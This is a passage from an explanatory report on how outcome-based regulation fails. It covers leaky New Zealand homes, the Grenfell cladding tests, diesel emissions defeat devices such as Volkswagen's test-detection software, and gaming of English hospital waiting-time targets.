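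The two diagnoses are compatible. The wording was clear enough for officials to fail a wall that had rotted, but it gave them little help in judging a drawing. They had hardly any measures or test procedures for deciding whether a building would meet the outcome statement before they certified it, so they relied on appraisals. Better-trained inspectors would have rejected more bad walls, and a required test of complete walls, with windows and joints in place, would have given average inspectors evidence to judge by. Mumford mainly blames a lack of expertise. The old committees had changed building standards slowly, by trial and error, whereas the new regime asked local officials to judge unfamiliar technology, which many of them could not do. The case against private certifiers is weaker, since the people Hunn and colleagues interviewed saw little difference in performance between private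 certifiers and councils.

The abstract of *Regulatory regimes and accountability* (May, 2007) reports gaps in accountability where governments regulate for results or regulate whole systems. These gaps appear in food safety and nuclear power as well as in buildings. In New Zealand, so many people contributed to a wall that each could regard its performance as somebody else's job.

### Grenfell Tower

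England had a test for complete walls. Requirement B4 of the Building Regulations 2010 requires external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", taking into account the building's height, use and position. Like New Zealand's clause on moisture, it does not define "adequately". Government guidance called Approved Document B offered two main ways to comply for a building over 18 metres tall.

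Under the first route, each component had to meet its own standard. The outer surface needed a rating called Class 0 or a European equivalent, and the insulation had to be of "limited combustibility". Under the second route, a laboratory tested the whole wall using the BS 8414 method. Technicians built a section of wall at least 8 metres high, lit a large stack of wood in an opening at the bottom, and recorded how quickly heat travelled upwards. The wall failed if, within 15 minutes, the temperature about 5 metres above the opening stayed more than 600°C above its starting level for at least 30 seconds. Some consultants also wrote "desktop studies", in which they used tests of other walls to argue that a new one would pass.

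The public inquiry's final (Phase 2) report on the fire, published in September 2024, describes in detail how three manufacturers presented their products.

The tower's new outer skin was made of Reynobond 55 PE, an Arconic panel with a polyethylene core between two thin aluminium sheets. Polyethylene burns readily, but Class 0 mostly concerned the surface of a material, so a panel with a dangerous core could still get the rating. Arconic sold the panel in two forms, one riveted flat to the building and the other folded into a shallow tray called a cassette. In European fire tests in the mid-2000s, the cassette did far worse than the riveted panel. Arconic did not give this result to the British Board of Agrément, a certification body. The board's 2008 certificate presented the panel's good rating without distinguishing between the two forms. Grenfell Tower had cassettes. The inquiry found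 that Arconic had deliberately concealed the extent of the danger from 2005 until after the fire. Arconic denies misleading anyone.

Most of the insulation at Grenfell was Celotex RS5000, a plastic foam board. It did not qualify as a material of limited combustibility, so Celotex needed a whole-wall test to sell it for tall buildings. A wall containing it failed in February 2014. For a second test in May, Celotex added fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards at critical points, and the wall passed. The Building Research Establishment (BRE) test report did not mention these boards, and Celotex advertised the insulation as acceptable for buildings above 18 metres. The inquiry called this a dishonest scheme and found that BRE staff had been complicit. Celotex has since said that the wall as advertised passed a later test. That wall had cement-based outer panels, which do not burn like polyethylene,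 so even a pass without the added boards would not have shown how the wall at Grenfell would perform in a fire.

A small part of the insulation was Kooltherm K15, made by Kingspan. A wall containing K15 had passed the test in 2005. Kingspan then marketed the board for tall buildings in general, though the pass applied only to the wall tested. It kept doing so after it changed the product in 2006 and after walls containing K15 performed disastrously in later tests.

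These cases show three of the six routes. Arconic and Kingspan chose what was counted by relying on a good result and leaving out bad ones. Celotex altered the record when it obtained and used a report that omitted the extra boards. It also recognised the test, in a crude way, by using those boards to build a safer wall for the laboratory than the one it described to customers. Much of this was fraud or close to it, whereas in New Zealand carelessness and ordinary commercial pressure explain most of what happened.

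Sixteen years before Grenfell, British officials had direct evidence that a product could meet Class 0 and still spread fire. After a cladding fire in Scotland in 1999, the government paid for large-scale tests, and in 2001 a wall with polyethylene-cored aluminium panels burned violently. The government did not publish the result and left Class 0 in the guidance.

The people who worked on the tower might still have noticed the problem, but the inquiry found that the architect, the contractors and the fire consultant each failed to establish whether the wall was safe and tended to assume that someone else had done so. The council's building inspectors also missed the fault and issued a completion certificate in 2016. The inquiry's first report, in October 2019, had already concluded that the walls did not comply with Requirement B4, because they had actively promoted the spread of fire. As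 in New Zealand, the failure to comply became obvious only after the harm had occurred.

### When the harm comes late

An outcome standard works best when the outcome arrives soon enough for someone to check it and respond. A leaking wall may look perfect for years, so when the council issues the certificate, it has to rely on a prediction of how the wall will perform.

Delay also weakens the penalty. The 1991 Act set a ten-year limit on civil claims about building work, but cladding had to last 15 years. If it fell off after 14 years, the wall had broken the code, but the owner could no longer sue. Easton finds little sign that the drafters had considered this case. Many owners who discovered the damage in time to sue found that the developer had dissolved the company that built their home. Under New Zealand law, a party that shares the blame may have to pay the shares of those that have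 disappeared, so councils, which can raise money from local taxes, were often the last ones left to pay.

Meanwhile the regulator learned very little. Owners kept quiet to protect the value of their houses. Most lawsuits were settled, many confidentially, so other builders and councils could not learn from them. A builder who saw one leak had reason to blame a faulty part and replace it, when the whole design was at fault. According to Scoop's *Government strengthens BIA, welcomes Hunn report*, the regulator did not tell the minister about the problem until 30 April 2002, and its chairman later apologised for this. The minister accepted that any earlier warning would have been anecdotal, but builders kept working while the evidence accumulated. PwC's consensus figure works out at roughly 2,500 failing homes for each year of construction, so each year of waiting for firmer evidence added about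 that many on average.

The delay at Grenfell was different, because the cladding was dangerous from the day it went up but the danger stayed hidden until a fire reached it. A safe wall and a lethal one can have identical records for decades if neither catches fire. Regulators therefore learn little about rare disasters from experience in use, and have to get most of their evidence beforehand from tests. This makes a misleading test report more damaging than it would be for a product that fails often and visibly.

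Slow damage is easier to catch early because an inspector can measure moisture inside a wall long before the frame rots. Hunn and colleagues supported a proposal to survey 400 homes this way, and also wanted the regulator to monitor how approved products performed in use. Mumford similarly argues that the government should have treated the new code as an experiment and collected evidence on how new materials performed.

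### What the two countries changed

New Zealand passed a new Building Act in 2004. The abstract of Mumford's thesis, *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, describes the new regime as still performance-based but more conservative. Councils now needed accreditation, and an outside body assessed their skills, staff and procedures. Private organisations could also apply, but when Layton wrote some years later, 69 councils and no private organisations were accredited. A government review in 2009 found that designers tended to think builders were responsible for meeting the code, while builders thought the council was. The government then proposed to state in law that both were accountable.

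Accreditation and stricter rules did not fully solve the problem. BRANZ (2020) reported that several recent studies had found leaks in houses less than ten years old, and that people in the industry blamed some of the industry's own practices. The report gives no rate to compare with the 1990s, so it does not show that the reforms failed.

England relied more on prescription. In December 2018 the government banned combustible materials from the external walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres tall, with limited exceptions. A good result in the whole-wall test no longer makes a combustible panel acceptable on these walls. The Building Safety Act 2022 created a national Building Safety Regulator, which must approve the design of a new high-rise residential building before construction starts and check the building again before people move in. In February 2025 the government accepted all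 58 of the inquiry's recommendations, some of them only in principle, and in March it removed Class 0 from the guidance. The regulator became a separate public body in January 2026.

The 2022 Act also gave owners longer to sue over a home that was unfit to live in. The limit had been six years, and is now 15 years for new homes and 30 for those finished before the change.

New Zealand has loosened some of its controls. A 2025 law makes it easier for councils to accept building products certified overseas, which should increase choice and lower prices but makes councils depend more on other people's certificates. In August 2025 the government announced that it would make each party liable only for its own share of the damage, which would give councils less reason to be overcautious. But if a builder has gone out of business by the time a wall fails, the owner would have to pay the builder's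 share unless a warranty or insurance covers it.

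## How did diesel cars pass the emissions test and pollute on the road?

Emissions regulators had a numerical limit and precise instruments, and a laboratory could measure a car's exhaust in half an hour. Even so, millions of diesel cars passed the official test and then emitted several times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that worsen smog and asthma. Some cars had software written to behave differently during the test. For many others, the test covered too little of ordinary driving to show how they would perform on the road.

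### The test on rollers

A manufacturer must show that a new model meets the emission limits before selling it. Technicians drive the car on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. They follow a fixed profile that sets the speed for every second of the test. The main US profile imitates a city route with frequent stops and covers 11 miles in about 31 minutes. The laboratory collects the exhaust and calculates how much of each pollutant the car emitted per mile or kilometre. In Europe, the NOx limit for diesel cars was 180 milligrams per kilometre under the Euro 5 standard and 80 under Euro 6, which took effect in September 2014.

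Regulators published the profile and the other test conditions so that any laboratory could repeat the test and every manufacturer faced the same one. But *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) points out that manufacturers also knew exactly what a car would go through as a result.

This would matter less if reducing NOx cost nothing. The three main methods all have drawbacks:

- *Exhaust gas recirculation* sends some exhaust back into the engine. It lowers NOx but produces more soot, which clogs the car's soot filter.
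- *A NOx storage catalyst* traps the gas for 30 to 300 seconds and then needs a burst of extra fuel to clear it. This uses more fuel and also adds soot.
- *Selective catalytic reduction* sprays a urea solution into the exhaust. It removes more NOx than a storage catalyst, but it is more complex and someone has to keep refilling the tank.

Contag and colleagues cite a complaint by New York's attorney general that Volkswagen's soot filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, although the company had to make it last 120,000. A driver notices a failed filter or a higher fuel bill, but not a rise in NOx. Manufacturers therefore had a reason to run emission controls fully during the test and less at other times.

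### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

A defeat device is a part or software that weakens a vehicle's emission controls in normal use but not in the official test. US rules forbid them, with exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage. Contag and colleagues divide a defeat device into two components, a monitor that checks for evidence that no test is under way and a switch that changes how the engine runs when the monitor finds it.

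They reconstructed Volkswagen's device from engine software on the company's own repair website and from documents that car enthusiasts trade online. Bosch supplied the engine computer and its code, and Volkswagen chose the settings. Bosch had labelled the monitor the "acoustic condition", as if it controlled engine noise. It worked in four steps:

1. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. If all were within range, it assumed that a test might be under way and ran the engine cleanly. In one version the temperature range was −50 to 140°C, and the pressure only had to exceed 795 hectopascals, roughly the pressure at an altitude of 2,000 metres. Nearly every journey met these conditions.
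2. As the car moved, the software compared the time and distance travelled with pairs of curves. Each pair gave the shortest and longest distance that fitted a particular speed profile at each moment.
3. If the car went outside a pair of curves, the software ruled out that profile. For example, a car that covers 15 kilometres in its first ten minutes cannot be on the US city test, which takes half an hour to cover 18.
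4. Once the software had ruled out every profile, it switched to its road settings. In the US cars these reduced exhaust recirculation and urea, cleared the storage catalyst less often and changed the timing of fuel injection.

Bosch's documents show no curves in 2005 and 2006, five pairs in 2007 and seven by 2009, and later software had ten. Some of the later curves were loose, and one pair fitted ten known test cycles, so an ordinary journey could easily fit it too. Volkswagen therefore added a steering check for the last three pairs. The software ruled them out if the driver turned the wheel more than 20 degrees from straight ahead for over a second, since a technician testing a car on rollers has no reason to steer. Contag and colleagues found this check in Passat software from December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions.

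They also wrote a program that searched engine software for such curves, taking less than two minutes per copy on average. It found a potential defeat device in 406 of the 924 versions it successfully analysed (the paper's introduction gives the total as 926). At least one profile was active in 333 of the 406. The results show that the device survived eight years of updates and spread across more than a dozen models, but they can't be used to estimate the share of Volkswagens that used it, because the versions were not a random sample of cars.

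### Why a crude monitor is enough

The monitor can make two kinds of mistake, and only one of them hurts the manufacturer.

| | During the official test | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Engine runs cleanly | The car passes | Mistake: the manufacturer loses a little of the saving |
| Engine runs with weaker controls | Mistake: the car may fail | The manufacturer gets the saving it wanted |

A designer can therefore make the software treat every drive as a test until it detects a condition that occurs on the road but never in the test.

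Some Cadillacs were stalling, so from 1991 General Motors programmed their engines to burn a richer mixture of fuel whenever the heating or air conditioning was on. The official test ran with both off, so it missed the extra emissions. In 1993 the US regulator, the EPA, measured up to 10 grams of carbon monoxide per mile with the system on, against a limit of 3.4. *A Historical Review of the U.S. Vehicle Emission Compliance Program* (He and Jin, 2017) recounts that the agency found this by chance while developing new test cycles with a Cadillac that General Motors had lent it. The company called the matter a dispute about how to interpret the rules, but EPA investigators found records showing that its technicians knew about the extra emissions.

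The Fiat 500X's software had one group of settings for the official approval test and another for "real driving", as Bosch's documents labelled them. The test settings could clear the NOx storage catalyst only during the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started. After that, only the road settings could clear it, and they did so less often. The European laboratory test lasted about 20 minutes, so it ended before the test settings stopped clearing the catalyst.

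A week before a German environmental group accused the 500X of exceeding the limits, Fiat Chrysler said its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test. This may have been literally true, because a timer measures only elapsed time. A driver with a 15-minute commute would also have had the clean settings all the way to work.

This one-sidedness makes it hard to solve the problem by adding another fixed test. The EPA had one standard cycle in 1972 and later expanded to five, to cover more kinds of driving, including with the air conditioning on. The added cycles would have caught the Cadillac. But once a new cycle is public, a manufacturer can add another pair of curves for it.

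### The truck engines of 1998

In the 1990s the EPA dealt with a similar case involving trucks. Its laboratory test measured engines at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the results. The test imitated stop-and-go town driving, according to Truckinginfo's *Engine Manufacturers to Pay $83.4 Million in EPA Fines*. The EPA accused seven manufacturers of programming their engines to switch to a fuel-saving mode at highway speeds. The agency claimed this raised NOx two to three times, according to a court opinion in the Environmental Law Reporter.

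Leo Breton, an EPA engineer, had built equipment that could measure exhaust while a vehicle was moving. When colleagues used it on trucks in Virginia to collect data for a new regulation, the emission controls did not behave as they expected. An engine manufacturer also gave the EPA information about competing manufacturers. The portable equipment was not yet accurate enough for court, so the EPA tested engines in the laboratory and got very different results on the official cycle than on slightly altered versions of it.

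The manufacturers settled in October 1998. The settlement cost them over a billion dollars, including $83.4 million in penalties, then the largest civil penalty in US environmental law, according to EPA's *Mack Trucks Diesel Engine Settlement*. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, estimate the excess emissions at more than a million tons of NOx, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths.

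The companies denied breaking the law, and Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'* reports their claim that the agency had known about the engines. An essay from the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the engines met the EPA's standards precisely, on the EPA's own tests, with controls the agency had approved. This is a fair description of the measurements and a good one of proxy satisfaction, but it is weaker as a defence. The EPA had prohibited defeat devices since 1972, so the law required more than passing the test. Because the case was settled, no trial tested either side's account of what the EPA knew.

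Coglianese and Nash's longer study, *The Law of the Test* (2017), concludes that the truck makers used the freedom an outcome standard gave them to invent ways to pass the test without serving its purpose.

### Why did the lesson stay with trucks?

The EPA responded to the 1998 case by setting limits that applied across a wide range of truck operation, including highway driving, and by requiring manufacturers to measure emissions from trucks in regular service. EPA (2005) applied the measurement requirement to heavy diesel vehicles from the 2007 model year.

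The EPA did not do the same for cars. *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), a report by the agency's Office of Inspector General, records the agency's three reasons: diesel cars were too small a part of the market to justify special attention, Volkswagen had not disclosed its software as the rules required, and the agency relied on the standard test cycles. The first reason is understandable, since diesels made up less than 1% of US car sales. The second explains little, because a firm that installs a secret device is unlikely to declare it. The agency's reliance on the standard cycles was the real weakness.

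Officials tested cars after sale, and from 2004 manufacturers also had to test privately owned cars at around 10,000 and 50,000 miles. But these tests used the standard laboratory procedure, which a Volkswagen's software could detect as easily at 50,000 miles as when the car was new. Repeating the standard test can find worn parts, but to find a defeat device, someone has to drive the car in a way its software does not recognise as a test. Christopher Grundler, who ran the EPA's transport office, conceded this after the scandal. CCJ's *EPA could have caught Volkswagen early on* reports that the software would have failed the tests the agency already used for heavy trucks.

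Outside experts told the inspectors that there had been no clear warning, partly because they had assumed that the risk of heavy penalties and a damaged reputation would deter manufacturers. Earlier cases gave some reason to doubt that assumption. The EPA had already caught Volkswagen in 1974 failing to disclose two devices on about 25,000 cars. General Motors paid a civil penalty of $11 million over 470,000 Cadillacs, or about $23 a car, although recalls and other remedies brought its total cost to an estimated $45 million.

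### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Researchers discovered the excess pollution while comparing how well NOx controls worked in different countries. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, hired West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on US roads with portable measuring equipment, and Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) published the results that May. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US NOx limit and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW, stayed within the expected range. This showed that a diesel could be clean on ordinary roads, so Volkswagen could not simply blame the driving conditions.

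Even then, it took 16 months to establish the cause. He and Jin describe how the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's emissions regulator, investigated. Volkswagen said there was a technical fault and in December 2014 began recalling about 500,000 US cars for a software update. In May 2015 CARB tested an updated car and found that its NOx emissions on the road were still far too high.

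CARB then ran one phase of the standard city test repeatedly, a sequence that no official test contains. The update made the car spray more urea just after starting, but NOx kept rising as the test went on, even though the catalyst was hot enough to work. None of the faults that Volkswagen suggested could explain this. CARB and the EPA then refused to certify the company's 2016 diesels until it gave a better explanation, and on 3 September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed a defeat device. More than a year of questions had not produced this admission, but the refusal did because Volkswagen could not sell the cars without a certificate.

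The EPA announced its accusation on 18 September, saying that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. In November it accused Volkswagen of using a similar device on larger engines, which it said emitted up to nine times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

### High emissions without a proven cheat

European road measurements showed that the problem extended beyond Volkswagen. In October 2014, almost a year before the scandal, ICCT (2014) published results for 15 recent diesel cars from several manufacturers, driven for 6,400 kilometres over 97 trips. Their average NOx emissions were about seven times the Euro 6 limit, according to Zemo Partnership's *On-road NOx emissions exceed Euro 6 limits by 7 times*. Imperial College London's *Cars under new EU rules produce 4.5x more pollution on average* reports its researchers' later measurements of 39 Euro 6 diesels.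 The campaign group Transport & Environment (2018) analysed more than 700,000 readings that other researchers took between 2011 and 2017, using roadside sensors that measure the exhaust of passing cars.

| Source | Cars | Average, as a multiple of the limit | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCT | 15 recent diesels | About 7 | Wide |
| ICCT, in a later paper | Euro 5 diesels | 4.1 | Just over 1 to 11 |
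| Imperial College London | 39 Euro 6 diesels | 4.5 | 1 to 22 |
| Transport & Environment | Euro 6 diesels at the roadside | About 5.6 | Not given |

The averages differ because the road tests used different cars, routes and methods. All the tests found large differences between models, including some that almost met the limit. So the technology for cleaner diesels existed, and many manufacturers were not using it fully.

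Between 2000 and 2014, Europe cut its NOx limit for diesel cars by 85%, but emissions on the road fell by only about 40%, according to ICCT's *Emisiones en carretera de automóviles diésel de última generación* (2014). The ratio of road emissions to the limit therefore roughly quadrupled, while a regulator who looked only at laboratory results would have seen steady progress.

Nobody has shown that most of these cars had an illegal device. He and Jin explain that cold weather, hills and hard acceleration can all raise emissions, and that a manufacturer may design controls to work only under narrow laboratory conditions. The European test used gentle acceleration and ran at a mild temperature. Some manufacturers reduced NOx control in cooler weather and said this protected the engine, a claim that European courts later had to judge. The EPA also accepts that a defeat device can result from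 poor design rather than an intent to deceive.

In July 2021 the European Commission found that BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had colluded to limit the effectiveness of their diesel emission controls. They had agreed not to compete by cleaning the exhaust better than the law required, so none of them had to fear that a rival would offer a cleaner car.

Excess emissions harm health whether or not they are legal. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *New study quantifies global health, environmental impacts of excess nitrogen oxide emissions* reports an estimate that diesel NOx above laboratory levels caused 38,000 early deaths worldwide in 2015. About 11,400 were in the European Union, six in ten of them from cars and other light vehicles, and 1,100 were in the United States. ICCT (2017) notes that heavy vehicles caused ten times as much of the US harm as light ones, so light diesels caused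 roughly 100 deaths there, compared with nearly 7,000 in Europe. Europe had far more diesel cars, many of them Volkswagens with the device, so the comparison cannot show how much of the harm came from fraud and how much from weak testing. It does suggest that dirty diesel cars did more harm in Europe than in the United States, where regulators exposed the fraud.

### Taking the test onto the road

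The United States and Europe responded differently. The EPA kept its standard cycles and added "special testing", in which it varies those cycles, uses new ones or measures emissions on the road. It warned manufacturers in September 2015 that it might test any car under conditions that drivers could reasonably encounter. The new testing led the agency to accuse Fiat Chrysler in January 2017 of using an illegal device in diesel Jeep Grand Cherokees and Ram trucks. The agency's Office of Inspector General judged the new controls effective, but also found that the agency had no comprehensive measures of whether its programme for cars was succeeding.

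From September 2017, Europe required new types of car to pass a road test, called the Real Driving Emissions test, as part of the approval process. The car carries portable emissions equipment on public roads for 90 to 120 minutes, divided roughly equally between town, country and motorway driving. Its speed at each moment depends on the traffic, so its software cannot compare the journey with a known speed profile.

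The test at first let a car emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams per kilometre instead of 80. *Dirty diesel cars tested*, an article written before the rule took effect, objected that this was the first time a Euro standard had raised an emission limit. The multiple fell to 1.43 for new types in 2020 and to 1.1 in 2023. Some margin is justified because portable equipment is less accurate than a laboratory's. But a margin that shrank from 110% to 10% in six years probably covered more than measurement error, and gave manufacturers time to redesign their cars.

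The test also excludes altitudes above 1,300 metres and very cold weather, and its first version left out emissions from a cold engine. In the outer part of the permitted range, such as on a freezing day, officials divide the measured emissions by 1.6 before comparing them with the limit. In the first years, a car could therefore emit up to 269 milligrams per kilometre in those conditions and still pass, more than three times the laboratory limit. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Truck Loopholes 101* describes the same problem in proposed US truck rules, where several modest allowances combine, so the strictest limit may be no stricter in practice than a weaker one.

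These boundaries still leave manufacturers some room to cheat, though less than before. Software could reduce NOx control above 1,300 metres without risking a failed road test, but few European drivers spend much time that high, so the manufacturer would gain little. A car that has to stay clean in most traffic, at most temperatures and for up to two hours will be clean for most of its life, so a manufacturer would have less to gain from detecting the test even if it still could.

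Transport & Environment's roadside readings are only a starting point for judging the reform, because they end in 2017 and nearly all the cars measured had passed only the laboratory test. Diesels from Euro 2 to Euro 5 averaged 1,000 to 1,150 milligrams per kilometre, with almost no improvement over two decades of tighter limits. The first Euro 6 cars averaged about 450, less than half as much but still far above the limit of 80. Later surveys have generally found much lower emissions from cars approved under the road test, though manufacturers also fitted better equipment in those years, partly to pass that test.

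European regulators began checking heavy trucks on the road several years before they began checking cars. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, found that an average modern 30-tonne truck emitted less NOx than an average modern diesel car. A truck burns far more fuel, so trucks probably emitted less because they had to control their emissions more strictly. Road checks are not a complete solution, however. Johnson, Scora and colleagues used the sensors on 72 diesel trucks in California, all with urea systems, and found that 12 emitted more than three times the NOx standard.

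The US truck rules also face political pressure. Cooke (2026), in *Diesel Emission Controls Work…Which Is Why They Are Under Attack*, credits the rules that followed the 1998 scandal with large cuts in soot and NOx, and says the EPA is now attacking the technology that made those cuts possible. Cooke works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for strict limits.

### Penalties and court cases

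Volkswagen's penalties were far larger than those of the 1990s. In October 2016 a US court approved settlements worth $14.7 billion over the smaller diesel engines, including about $10 billion for buying back cars. In January 2017 the company agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. That $4.3 billion alone comes to about $7,000 for each of the almost 600,000 affected US cars, some 300 times what General Motors had paid per Cadillac. Volkswagen's total cost in the United States and Canada had passed $23 billion by early 2017, according to He and Jin. Fiat Chrysler's US company pleaded guilty in 2022 over its Jeep and Ram diesels and agreed to pay about $300 million.

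Cases against individuals and claims by owners have taken much longer. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison, almost ten years after the company's admission. In October 2025 a trial opened at the High Court in London over owners' claims that Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën had also used defeat devices, which the companies deny. The court scheduled closing arguments for 2026. Some of the cars had been on the road for more than a decade by then, so a judgment against the manufacturers would come too late to prevent most of those cars' emissions.

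## What did hospital targets improve, and what did they distort?

Hospitals supply most of the figures that governments judge them by, whereas a laboratory can measure a car's exhaust. From 2001 the English government set targets for hospitals and ambulance services, mostly for waiting times, and managers who missed them risked losing their jobs. Reported waits fell sharply. Some staff falsified records, and some patients were harmed when no target covered their care, but the best studies suggest that the targets also shortened real waits and probably saved lives. The evidence is less favourable for two US schemes, one publishing death rates for surgeons' patients and the other penalising hospitals for readmitting patients.

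### Star ratings and managers' jobs

England's National Health Service (NHS) treats patients through local organisations called trusts. From 2001 to 2005, the government published an annual rating of zero to three stars for each hospital trust. It added ambulance trusts in 2002 and all other kinds in 2003. The rating combined about 50 measures but depended mostly on a few "key targets". An ambulance trust that reached fewer than 65% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes got no stars, however well it did on other measures.

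Bevan and Hamblin (2009) report in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* that the health secretary called the 12 hospitals with no stars in 2001 the "dirty dozen", and that six of their chief executives lost their jobs. In 2004 the *Sun* newspaper ran a two-page attack on the bosses of nine hospitals with no stars. Nurses at one hospital asked for changing rooms because strangers accosted them in the street when they wore their uniforms. Trusts with three stars got public praise and more freedom from central control.

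Bevan and Hamblin think public shame was the main reason the ratings worked. They cite an experiment in Wisconsin in which researchers publicised the safety records of some hospitals, sent other hospitals a private report and gave a third group nothing. The hospitals whose records were publicised made significantly greater efforts to improve, although they did not lose patients to better-rated competitors. England, however, combined public shame with the threat of dismissal, and Bevan and Hamblin accept that nobody has separated the effects of the two.

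### What improved?

Government auditors cited by Bevan and Hood reported that the share of patients spending more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in April to June 2004, even though more people were using the departments. Long waits for surgery and other planned admissions also fell. In March 2003, English hospitals reported almost nobody waiting more than 12 months, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Those countries had similar health services but no star ratings, and their reported waits did not generally improve.

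Ambulance services show most clearly how much the ratings mattered. The government had wanted them to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes since 1996, but few did so until the target began to affect their stars. Bevan and Hamblin's figures cover about 30 English trusts:

| Standard | Weight in the star rating | Trusts meeting it, 2000–01 | Trusts meeting it, 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|
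| 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 26 |
| 95% of life-threatening calls within 14 minutes (towns) or 19 (country) | Key target | 19 | 25 |
| 95% of other emergency calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Minor, then dropped in 2004 | 13 | 7 |
| 75% of other emergency calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 |

Wales had the same eight-minute target without the ratings and missed it. Its government then lowered the requirement to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005, which made the proxy easier to satisfy by changing the standard.

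### What did the targets distort?

The number of ambulance responses normally declines gradually with each extra minute of response time. When the Commission for Health Improvement, the NHS inspectorate, plotted response times for every English trust, it found odd patterns around eight minutes in about a third of them. Some had a spike at exactly eight minutes and then a sudden drop. Staff had "corrected" times that were slightly too long.

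The inspectors checked whether chance could explain these drops. They fitted a line to the number of calls answered at each point between seven and eight minutes, and used it to predict how many calls the trust should have answered between eight and nine. In most of the suspicious cases, the real number was outside the range expected by chance. The plots also ruled out gaming at one trust, which had a spike at every whole minute because staff were writing down times by hand and rounding them.

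False times explain only part of the improvement. The inspectors estimated that the worst corrections raised a trust's result by at most 6%, while results had risen by up to 20%. The definition of a life-threatening call was a bigger problem, since trusts classified from under 10% to over 50% of their emergency calls as life-threatening. Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms chose the category according to whether an ambulance could arrive in time, but the inspectors confirmed only one such case. A government audit in 2006 later found that six of 31 trusts had recorded response times inaccurately, and that some trusts had changed a call's category after the ambulance arrived.

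Trusts caught gaming their targets did not always stop. The inspectors had identified Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders, but auditors later found that its control room had altered the times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls between April 2005 and July 2006, up to three years after the inspectors' report.

In emergency departments, waits bunched just before four hours, though less dramatically. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, which left fewer ambulances for new calls. Others put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds to meet a separate target of giving emergency patients a bed within 12 hours.

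Hospitals reported that 96% of patients spent less than four hours in emergency departments in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had. Patients' memories are imperfect, so the gap does not measure falsification. Auditors had also found weaknesses in how departments recorded the time, so the hospitals' figures were not reliable either.

Auditors also found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists for appointments and surgery, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some changes were made by junior staff following a wrong procedure, while others looked deliberate. Spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Nobody audited the figures systematically, so the extent of gaming is unknown.

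The worst documented harm occurred at a large hospital that met its waiting target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. This did not require any false figures. A parliamentary committee reported in 2003 that at least 25 patients had lost their vision over two years. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this neglect of unmeasured work.

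### England compared with Scotland

The strongest defence of the targets comes from studies that test the hospitals' reported success. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared England with Scotland, which had the same health policy until 1999 but did not adopt England's target regime. They took the change in England's waits for planned admissions after 2000 and subtracted the change in Scotland's over the same period, which should cancel out anything that affected both countries equally.

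Propper and colleagues also measured waits differently from the targets. Hospitals could suspend patients from the official list, for example because a patient was not fit for surgery, and the time spent suspended did not count. The study counted the full time between the decision to admit a patient and the admission, so a hospital could not shorten these waits by suspending people.

By this measure, the targets reduced the average wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait (longer than nine in ten patients' waits) by 55 days. The shortest waits rose by about a day. Hospitals also admitted 11% more patients for planned care, with no detectable fall in emergency admissions. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, and deaths after heart attacks by 2.1 points.

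These figures depend heavily on what happened in Scotland. The study's coefficients imply that more than half of both the 13 days and the 55 days came from Scottish waits getting longer, and the rest from English waits getting shorter. The estimate is therefore right only if English waits would also have lengthened without the targets. Some evidence supports this assumption, since Wales and Northern Ireland had similar trends to Scotland, and England and Scotland had moved together before 1999. England also gave its hospitals more money during these years, but the result held when Propper and colleagues allowed for spending. Their related paper, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), found an effect in the same direction across data sources, though its size varied.

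To check that the targets were responsible, they also compared English hospitals with one another. They measured pressure on a hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would miss the target unless it treated them that quarter. When this share rose by one percentage point, the hospital admitted nearly 1% more patients, suspended about 2% more, and removed nearly 3% more from the waiting list.

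Propper and colleagues doubt that these suspensions and removals did harm, because death rates did not rise. But those rates cover only patients whom a hospital treated. As they acknowledge, people removed from the list may never have received hospital treatment, and the study could not follow them. Its findings are therefore good evidence only that patients who reached hospital did no worse under the targets.

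### Did the four-hour target save lives?

From 2004, every English emergency department had to meet the four-hour target, so researchers had no untargeted English hospitals for comparison. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) instead used the bunching as evidence. Hospitals had a strong incentive to meet the target. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the overall target in a given week paid about $300 for each patient who stayed longer than four hours, more than twice what it earned from an average emergency patient.

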